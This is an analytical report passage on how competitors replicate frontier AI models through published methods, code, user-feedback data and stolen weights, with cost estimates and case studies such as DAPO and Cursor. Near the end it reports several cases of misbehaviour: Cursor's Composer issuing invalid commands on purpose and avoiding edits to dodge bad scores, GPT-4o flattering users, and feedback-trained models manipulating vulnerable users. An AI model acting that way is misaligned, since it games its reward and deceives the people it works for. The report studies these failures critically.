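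Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three other bills to the annual defence package. All three concern China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic had asked for tighter chip controls, arguing that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Training a large student model does require them, but scarcity also makes distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because it gets repeated use out of one expensive query. Tighter controls could therefore lead Chinese developers to rely more on American models' answers, while limiting the size of the models they can train on those answers.

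## Repeating a large training run from its published method or its code

A rival can also try to repeat the training that produced a competitor's model. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training method, but not the training code or data. Other teams could try to repeat the training from that description, but had to work out the rest themselves.

### Attempts to reproduce R1

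Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, started Open-R1, one of the most thorough attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), the project set out to rebuild three stages: training a model on R1's reasoning, reinforcement learning without any such examples, and a longer process that combines the two. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that by May 2025 several teams had reached comparable performance with similar methods and public data.

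A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University did not match DeepSeek's result when it used only DeepSeek's published method. DeepSeek had applied its reinforcement learning to Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B, and the trained model solved 47% of the problems in the 2024 AIME. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model with a plain implementation of the method, and it solved only 30%.

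In that method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case. A program gives each answer a score of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The training software then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group:

advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

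In the plain version, the model's answers to a problem soon became nearly identical, so it stopped exploring new approaches. It also lost points whenever an answer hit the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. The team fixed these and other faults one at a time and recorded the AIME score after each change.

| Change | What it does | Score after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain version of the published method | 30% |
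| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Soft overlong punishment | Applies a penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit | 41% |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, so long answers count for more | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces problems that the model always or never solves | 50% |

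These changes are easy to make once someone knows about them. Clip-Higher mostly changes one number, the limit on how much a token's probability can rise at a time, which the team raised from 20% to 28%. Under the usual 20% limit, a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise almost to certainty. Dynamic sampling follows from the formula above, because if all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

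With all five changes, the model beat DeepSeek's by three points and needed half as many training steps. Yu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's paper left out critical details. They may be right, but the two teams also used different practice problems, which could explain part of the original 17-point gap. The contribution of each change is also uncertain. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one percentage point is less than a third of a problem, and each change might have added a different amount if the team had made them in a different order.

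Replacing DeepSeek's data was fairly easy. The team collected 17,000 maths problems from the web and official competition sites, and had a language model rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number a program could check. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 became one that asked for 11 + 2 + 6, or 19. A rival could not similarly collect records of how people use a company's product.

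The team published its results about eight weeks after R1 came out, so DeepSeek's omissions did not delay a capable competitor for long. It also released its code and data, which saved the next team most of this work. But the team had matched only one of DeepSeek's smaller experiments, not R1 itself, which is about 20 times the size of the Qwen model and solves about 80% of AIME problems.

### Equal ability without an identical copy

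A competitor only needs a model that does the same work equally well, and it can build one in a different way. None of these teams needed an exact duplicate of DeepSeek's model, which would have required the same data in the same order, the same random choices, and chips and software that rounded every number in the same way.

The history of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, shows that matching a model's performance can be much easier than replicating the model. Ben Cottier compared nine GPT-3-like models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, without trying to copy GPT-3. Meta's OPT-175B, the first deliberate replication that Cottier judged successful, took 23 months. He required a replica to have the same architecture and score within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.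 He has since said that he would probably no longer count OPT-175B, which would mean that nobody in the study had replicated GPT-3, although several companies had models as good or better.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they didn't appreciate how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. For other developers, the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. Data was a minor obstacle, since collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, a small fraction of the typical computing bill.

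| Estimate | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The replication was much cheaper, partly because Meta had chips that were up to six times as efficient and could use software and findings that others had published since. But Meta still needed trial and error. By these estimates, the final run made up 28% of its computing costs, compared with 24% of OpenAI's.

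Rethink Priorities also estimates that a larger budget could have made up for some inexperience in replicating GPT-3. With about $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven AI laboratories in 2022 could have done it, because they would have had to get almost everything right the first time. With about $10 million, a team could have afforded some failures, and about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large language models would have been enough.

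### What the code would save

DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, became famous for a training cost of $5.6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gets this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The number of hours is believable, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from the sizes of the model and its training data that the run should have taken about 2.5 million.

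But $5.6 million would pay only for the final run, not for the research that came before it. It is also a rental price. Buying the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster would have cost about $60 million, assuming a price of $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. DeepSeek has not confirmed that estimate, and not all of it would count toward V3, since the company can use its servers for years and for many models. The cost of developing V3 must therefore lie between $5.6 million and $1.6 billion.

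The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero cost even less. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it took 100,000 H800 hours, or $200,000 at the same rental rate. This helps explain why so many teams could attempt something similar once they had a good base model.

Stolen code mainly saves a developer from repeating the experiments that came before the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only a tenth of its $5 billion research computing budget for 2024 on final runs, which gives a rough idea of the possible saving. The saving would be less than the remaining $4.5 billion, because not all of that money went on experiments for the released models.

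The estimate rests on leaked financial documents that included projections for the end of 2024, and on guesses about individual models. For GPT-4.5, the largest of them, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and the high ends $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so experiments and other research probably accounted for most of the spending. Their share of the computation was smaller than their share of the spending, because, as Denain and Wu note, chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

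The potential saving may have grown since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though much of this will be spent on serving customers. Final training runs do not always grow as fast as budgets. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before.

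The rival would still need enough chips for the final run. Even on the low estimates, training GPT-4.5 took 3.6 million chip-days. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would need almost five years to do the same work, and the resulting model would be obsolete long before it was ready. A small developer that had OpenAI's code would therefore do better to apply the methods in it to a smaller model.

### What the finished code leaves out

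Finished code shows which choices a team made but usually not what else it tried. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find a reliable recipe for reinforcement learning. Their longest run took 100,000. Someone with the recipe could repeat that run with about a quarter of the study's compute, but would not learn from the code which other methods had looked promising and then failed.

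This matters as soon as the rival wants to change something. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that do well in short runs do worse than others in long ones, so a short test can lead a team to choose the worse method. Some of the changes they tried made training unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. A rival who tested one of these for 2,000 GPU-hours might see an improvement and adopt the change.

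Other choices look trivial but are essential. In reinforcement learning, one set of chips usually runs the model to produce answers while another updates the weights. The two sets use different software, which can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training method compares these probabilities, so the small errors distort its updates. MiniMax had found that the worst errors arose in the model's last layer and could be reduced by storing numbers there with more digits. This change raised Khatri and colleagues' estimate of the success rate their model would reach with unlimited computing from 52% to 61%. An engineer reading the code without an explanation could easily think the extra digits were unnecessary and remove them.

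### Faults in long runs

Any large run will suffer hardware failures. When Meta trained OPT-175B on about a thousand chips, its engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. In 2024, the company described a 54-day period of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. The run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78% of the interruptions. Engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times, because software handled the rest. A rival who stole such software would avoid much of the trouble Meta had with OPT-175B.

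Errors that do not stop the run can be worse. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, describes a rare bug that OpenAI found while training GPT-4.5, involving torch.sum, a standard function for adding numbers. The bug made some calculations wrong without causing an obvious failure, and OpenAI's engineers needed a lot of time to find its source. Stolen code would include the fix, but the rival could introduce similar bugs when it adapted the code to different machines.

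Training can also become unstable when nothing is broken. The loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, may suddenly jump and fail to come back down. Engineers then have to restart from an earlier copy of the weights, losing the training done since. DeepSeek reports that it never had to do this with V3. Good methods can evidently prevent this even in a run of nearly two months, but one success does not show how many smaller runs failed while DeepSeek was developing those methods.

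### Code written for particular chips

The code may also not suit the rival's hardware. V3 consists of many small networks, called experts, and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The experts sit on different machines, so data must constantly travel between them. H800 chips exchange data more slowly than H100s, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication software to send data while the chips were calculating. They also stored many numbers in eight bits instead of the usual sixteen, which saves memory and speeds up training on chips that support it.

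A company with the same chips and network could use this code almost unchanged. One with H100s would need it less, because their faster links reduce the problem it solves. A company using Google's TPUs would have to rewrite much of it but could keep the underlying ideas.

Even a model's developer may be unable to reuse its own training code unchanged for a larger model. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the software it had used for GPT-4, according to *GPT-4.5*, a note on Glenn Lockwood's website. A rival that had stolen GPT-4's training code would have faced the same problem in building a successor.

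### Tacit knowledge

Some of what a team knows never gets into code or documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers, executives and other staff hold critical knowledge in their heads. The staff could write down much of it if asked, but they would struggle to explain the rest, which is called tacit knowledge.

Yu and colleagues describe some of the judgement involved. They tracked the length of the model's answers because longer answers usually meant that it was learning to reason, but length could also stagnate or fall for long periods in a healthy run. They also tracked how varied the answers were, since too little variety meant that the model had stopped exploring and too much often meant that it was producing gibberish. A rising score on the practice problems did not reliably predict performance on new ones. The researchers warn that small changes in data or settings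 can greatly change the result, and that even carefully reasoned changes often do not work as expected.

Studies of other technologies suggest that lacking such knowledge can be a serious barrier. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. The reproductions of R1 are evidence that the barrier is lower in AI, at least for experienced teams. A researcher can often run a small test in hours, compare the result with a published score and try again. This is much harder for a run that takes months and thousands of chips, where a team may get only one attempt.

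Hiring is the most direct way to obtain tacit knowledge. A rival with both the code and one of the engineers who wrote it would be much better off than a rival with either alone. Experience with similar projects can also be enough. ByteDance, for example, did not need anyone from DeepSeek because its staff already knew how to train large models.

### Evidence that repetition is getting easier

In 2025, members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4. Weights & Biases attributes this to the training system OpenAI had built for GPT-4.5. The estimate is good evidence that a run that once needed a large organisation can become routine within a few years. It is weaker evidence about what rivals could do, because those five to ten people would have OpenAI's latest software, its chips and the experience of training a larger model. They would also be repeating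 a model that was by then more than two years old.

Published research is making reinforcement learning less of a gamble for everyone. Khatri and colleagues found that, for stable methods, a simple curve predicts how a model's success rate will rise with computing:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computing used so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling the model approaches. M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with M at 10,000 GPU-hours and B at 1. It would reach 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. A team that sees the curve flattening can stop and spend its money on something else.

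The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Their recipe combined techniques that others had already published, and in their tests it beat the recipes from DeepSeek, ByteDance and MiniMax. They published it nine months after R1, so anyone could then read how to improve on DeepSeek's published method.

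Tests of these forecasts mostly used a model with 8 billion parameters and maths problems that a program can check. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that such predictions are highly reliable in maths up to twice the computing already used, but vary more on coding and planning tasks. Forecasting that far ahead helps a team decide whether to finish a run, but a small developer cannot use it to predict the result of a run a hundred times as large as its own. Companies that can afford big experiments therefore keep an advantage.

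### Why extra chips may not shorten the run

Some of the time in reinforcement learning is also hard to buy back. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on tasks that take the agent eight hours each, and that it updates the weights 1,000 times. Before each update, it waits for the latest version of the model to finish its tasks. The waiting alone takes

1,000 × 8 hours = 8,000 hours, or 333 days

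With more chips, the company could have the model attempt more tasks at once and learn more from each update, but each batch would still take eight hours. Maths problems take far less time, which is one reason other teams could test DeepSeek's method within weeks. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 updates, which would take almost seven years with eight-hour tasks.

The company can shorten the wait by overlapping the steps, so that some chips keep producing new attempts while others update the weights. If the company starts a new batch of tasks every hour, one batch also finishes every hour once the first is done. It can then make 1,000 updates in about 1,000 hours, or 42 days.

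Running eight batches at once requires about eight times as many chips, though for an eighth of the time. The model also changes up to eight times during an attempt, so the finished attempt may show mistakes that the current model no longer makes. The training software partly corrects for this by comparing how likely each token was when the model wrote it with how likely it is now, but the correction becomes less reliable the more the model has changed.

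Khatri and colleagues tried different limits on this lag and found that a limit of eight updates worked best. With overlapping, the model reached about the same ceiling as with a more common method, which produces a large batch of answers and then makes several updates from it. Overlapping used less computing because fewer chips sat idle. The tests used maths problems, however, and nobody has shown that the same limit would suit tasks that last for hours.

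A company could also use shorter tasks, faster chips or fewer, larger updates. Each may help, but short tasks may not teach the model to handle long ones, and increasing the size of updates helps less beyond a certain point. In the example, a rival that stole the code on the day the owner finished training would be at least 42 days behind, even with the same number of chips and no mistakes. If it stole the weights instead, it could start using the model at once.

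## Training on the data of one's own users

A rival with the code and enough chips still needs the training data, and it cannot record how people react to a product it does not have. The engineers who build the coding tool Cursor have described in some detail how they train models on such reactions.

### How Cursor learns from its users

Cursor is a code editor made by the American company Anysphere. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

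Cursor uses the programmers' choices as scores for reinforcement learning. Suppose it wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained to maximise its score learns to make no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's real scoring also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

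In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its model that edits files and runs commands to carry out longer tasks. In each cycle, the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into scores, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The table combines Jain's figures with those in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

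| | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Whether the programmer accepts a suggestion | How users respond to the model's edits and answers |
| Time per update | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Reported effect | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, 10.3% less delay |

Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about the same number as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came from showing them fewer unwanted suggestions. Cursor measured Composer's gains by comparing versions among real users. It did not publish the number of users or the margin of error, and outsiders cannot check the results for either product.

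### Why the code is not enough

Other programmers have copied Cursor's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version built on Continue, a free coding assistant. The modified assistant reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user does something else or ten seconds pass. Anyone can run this software, but doing so does not give them data from Cursor's users.

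GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, is a similar case. Jain recounts that in 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar worked out how Copilot decided whether to show a suggestion. Copilot used a simple formula with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the result was below 15%. Thakkar had found the formula but not its training data, and Cursor's engineers could only guess what GitHub had trained it to predict.

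A thief could also steal the records of past use, but they would fit the thief's own model less well. Cursor's training method adjusts the weights in this direction:

average of [score × gradient of log p(suggestion)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to a suggestion, and the gradient is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. The calculation is correct only if the averaged suggestions come from the model being trained. Each update changes the model's behavior, so Cursor has to release the updated model and collect new reactions.

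If programmers rejected an old model's frequent proposals to delete a failing test, a new model that never proposes this learns almost nothing from those rejections. The old records also contain no reactions to whatever the new model proposes instead. Developers can partly correct for the difference, as they do when they overlap batches in a long run. But if the new model is 50 times as likely as the old one to make a particular suggestion, the correction counts one record 50 times, so one careless keypress can distort the result.

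The programmers' requests stay useful for longer than their reactions. A rival could set its own model the same tasks, or train it on code that programmers had accepted. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* provides some evidence that old records are valuable. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between programmers and coding agents. Earlier models must have produced most of the agents' side of these interactions, since Grok 4.5 did not yet exist. A stolen log could therefore help with the early stages of training, but the thief would still need its own users to continue as Cursor does.

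Owners may also benefit from a feedback loop, in which a better model attracts more users, whose data make the model better still. Any such loop has not been strong enough to keep competitors out. GitHub started selling Copilot in 2022, before Cursor launched, and could have learned from its users, yet Cursor grew into a company worth $60 billion. Programmers can switch tools easily, and price or a better underlying model may matter more to them than small improvements from user feedback.

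### What users allow

A company cannot train on everything its users do. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may store and train on a user's code, prompts and editing actions if the user turns off Privacy Mode. Cursor promises never to train on the user's code while the mode is on, including when the user works with Grok 4.5. Companies that supply the models may still keep prompts that their software flags as possible abuse, so that they can investigate them.

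Cursor said that about half of its users had Privacy Mode on in May 2025 (cited in Willison, 2025). The other half, whose data Cursor can train on, may not be typical. A bank is more likely to protect its code than a student is, so the training data probably contain too little code from the large, private projects that the best-paying customers work on.

Anthropic does not train on the code or prompts that business customers send to Claude Code, its coding tool, unless they choose to provide them for training. Individual users can decide whether to allow training on their data. Under terms Anthropic introduced in 2025, it keeps their data for up to five years if they allow training, and normally for 30 days if they do not.

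A company's promises to customers also limit what data it can share. According to an undated entry for Cursor in Slack's app directory, Cursor may use data collected with Privacy Mode off to improve its product, "but never for third-party training". Yet Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, five weeks before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's developer, Anysphere. The release did not necessarily break the promise, because the entry may be out of date or SpaceXAI may never have received the user data itself. Cursor did not explain the arrangement when it announced the model.

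A buyer cannot simply rewrite such promises either. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company might break the law by quietly changing its terms to let it train AI on customers' data.

### What a tenth of the users costs a rival

Suppose a company's coding assistant has 10 million sessions a day, and 2% of them produce a usable signal. The company collects 200,000 signals a day, or 36 million over a 180-day training run. A rival with a tenth of the sessions collects 20,000 a day and needs 1,800 days, almost five years, to reach the same total. Buying more chips can shorten some of the waiting in a training run, but not the time it takes to collect these signals from users.

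The rival may not need nearly as much data, however. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly as the amount of training text to the power 0.1. If the same were true of user signals, the rival could stop after 180 days with 3.6 million of them, and its error would compare with the owner's as follows:

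rival's error / owner's error = 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26

The rival's error would be only 26% higher than the owner's, so if the owner's assistant failed at 10% of tasks, the rival's would fail at 12.6%. The owner would need about 1,000 times as much data to halve its own error.

This reply is persuasive, but the 26% is very uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they satisfy users. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind estimated an exponent of 0.28 for the part of the error that more data can remove. On that estimate, training on a tenth of the data would almost double that part of the error.

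Small differences also add up over a long task. If an agent must get 100 steps right and has a 1% chance of failing each one, it finishes 37% of its tasks. If the chance is 1.26%, it finishes 28%.

The calculation also treats all signals as equally useful, regardless of when the company collected them. Jackson and colleagues say that even fresh signals are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. If Cursor spent its whole five-hour cycle collecting data, a product with a tenth of the users would need 50 hours to fill the same batch. It could update its model 86 times in 180 days, compared with 864 times for Cursor. The real difference would be smaller, because Cursor spends part of each cycle on computing and testing, and the rival could accept smaller batches. The rival's handicap would still be bigger than the 26% suggests.

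### Buying the users

A company without enough users can buy a product that has them. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX and Anysphere had already spent months training a model together.

The price is a poor measure of what the data alone are worth. SpaceX also got Cursor's engineers, customers and revenue, and it paid entirely in shares, as Shah and Kalia report. SpaceX had just gone public and its valuation soon reached $2.64 trillion, so those shares amounted to only about 2% of the company.

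Grok 4.5 is the first indication of what SpaceX gained. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in the company's own chart the model beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several key benchmarks and costs less than half as much. But SpaceXAI did not claim that Grok 4.5 beat the largest and latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Trillions of tokens of user data had not put the company in the lead, and the comparison cannot show how far behind it would have been without that data.

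On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust of Elon Musk's companies as the reason. According to the post, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. OpenAI also cited Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

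OpenAI did not mention user data, but it had reason to worry about it. Cursor offers models from several developers, so its owner can collect OpenAI's answers and see which ones programmers keep. That would help a rival copy OpenAI's models and find their weaknesses. But the amount of data at stake was limited. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

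OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, the week SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The agreement strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their answers, and adds OpenAI's most capable model, Astra. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI apparently cared more about controlling how SpaceX used its models' answers than about keeping them out of a competitor's product.

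Anthropic had gone further in a similar case in June 2025, when it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase later fell through. A company that buys a product to gain its users may lose access to the models that attracted some of them.

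### Paid experts, artificial tasks and simulated users

Developers can also pay people to write and judge answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train versions of GPT-3. People preferred the answers of one of these versions, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. However, most of the requests the contractors worked on came from OpenAI's customers.

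At one minute each and $50 an hour, 36 million judgements would cost $30 million. A careful review of a code change might take ten minutes, which would raise the cost to $300 million. OpenAI or Google could afford this, but a company of MiniMax's size could not. Even a skilled reviewer would not know what the programmer really wanted, or whether the change was still in use a month later.

Artificial tasks with automatic scoring are cheaper to repeat, and they work well for coding because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, software can imitate a programmer's computer quite faithfully. Cursor itself relies heavily on such tasks. It built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, and attributes the improvement over the previous Composer to more training, more complex artificial tasks and new learning methods. A rival could have started from the same open model and built its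 own tasks.

Composer 2.5 came close to the frontier. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that, on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at GPT-5.5's highest reasoning setting but beat it at lower ones. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 a task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at full effort. Much of Composer's ability must have come from Moonshot's base model and the artificial tasks, though Cursor designs those tasks to resemble what its users do.

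Automatic scoring does not measure everything programmers care about. In 2025, the research organisation METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real software tasks. Its code passed the automatic tests in 38% of them, but none of that code was ready to use without further work. Problems included missing tests and poor formatting. Newer models may do better, but training a model only to pass tests does not reward it for qualities the tests do not measure.

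Another model can play the user, though Jackson and colleagues object that an imitation always introduces errors. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) supports them. Developers usually ask an ordinary assistant to pretend to be a user, but it tends to be too clear and cooperative. The researchers instead trained a model on real people's conversations with ChatGPT. When this more realistic model replaced the assistant as the user asking for help with coding and maths, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 75% to 57%. Simulated users can evidently be improved, but in this case that required real user data. The conversations came from a public collection, so a rival could make a start without users of its own.

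Theft is the remaining option, and suppliers are an obvious target, as the April 2026 theft from Mercor showed. The material that Mercor's experts write can reveal which tasks the developers consider important and how they want answers scored. It also stays useful longer than user reactions, because the value of a well-written solution does not depend on which model learns from it. But it is only a substitute for user data like Cursor's.

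### When users reward the wrong thing

User data can also make a model worse. Cursor once discarded records in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the scoring.

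Someone who stole Cursor's early records would not see the broken commands that Cursor had thrown away, and could easily train a model with the same bad habit. The record of how Cursor corrected its scoring may be as valuable as the data.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they want their work done and will complain if it is not. This does not always hold. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It started to withdraw the update three days later.

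In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The comparison among users could not reveal the problem because it measured the same short-term approval that had helped cause it.

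The damage can also be limited to a few people, which makes it harder to spot. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on the reactions of simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise them and treat them differently, while behaving normally with everyone else.

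Programmers can misjudge whether a tool helps them, even though code either works or fails. In another METR study from 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools (mostly Cursor) and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, so the slowdown may no longer apply. The misjudgement is still a reason to prefer signals such as whether an edit stays in the code over what users say they like.

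### How much ability comes from user data

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of a frontier model's ability comes from user data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without it. Cursor's test of Composer comes closest, but it measured only what a further round of user feedback added to an already good model, not the value of all the user data that went into the model before.

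The available evidence suggests that user data are not essential for training a model to reason well. DeepSeek had few users when it released R1, and it trained the model's reasoning mainly on problems that a program could check. Under its policy on business customers, Anthropic does not train on most of its customers' professional work by default, yet it has built a leading coding model.

User data seem to matter more for giving people the kind of answer they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When the researchers increased the website's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model did not improve on a general knowledge test, so the benefit was largely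 specific to what those visitors asked and liked.

The advantage of having many users may change as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect people to leave future agents working for several hours before checking the result. Each response would be more informative, since it would concern finished work, but Cursor would collect fewer responses and wait longer for each. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organisations. To train an equivalent, a competitor would need that organisation's programmers to use its product, because public code or a general log would not be enough.

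## Weights at development sites and at inference sites

A rival that steals the finished weights doesn't need a training run or the owner's code, data, users or experienced engineers, because the weights already contain what these produced. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the thief can also remove many of the model's safeguards with a little further training, which leaves the capabilities intact.

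By 2024, RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model that followed in January 2024. Meta had already given copies to approved outside researchers, and Mistral had given them to an early customer.

### How the sites differ

Development sites, where a company trains and tests its models, use the weights very differently from inference sites.

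| | Development sites | Inference sites |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and locations | A few clusters, but many successive versions | Many identical copies, often in many data centres |
| Who owns the hardware | The developer or a cloud provider | Usually a cloud provider, which may have other customers on the same network |
| People with access | Many researchers and engineers, unless the company restricts them | Potentially a small operations team, plus the provider's staff near the machines |
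| Need to change the files | Constant | None until the next release |
| Requests from outside | None necessary | Millions a day |
| Traffic | Irregular: code, data, copies of weights, results | Regular: requests come in and answers go out |
| What else is there | Unreleased models, code, training data, notes | Serving software and customers' requests |

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) consider weights more exposed at inference sites than at development sites in *CloakLM*. They argue that weights change constantly during training and stay in a few tightly managed clusters, while finished weights sit unchanged for long periods in the memory of rented chips. An intruder can therefore observe the same data repeatedly and fill in what they missed the first time.

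This account slightly understates the risk of theft during training. OpenAI and Anthropic also train largely on rented machines, and a copy of the weights saved late in a run may be nearly as useful to a thief as the final one.

### Which is easier to protect

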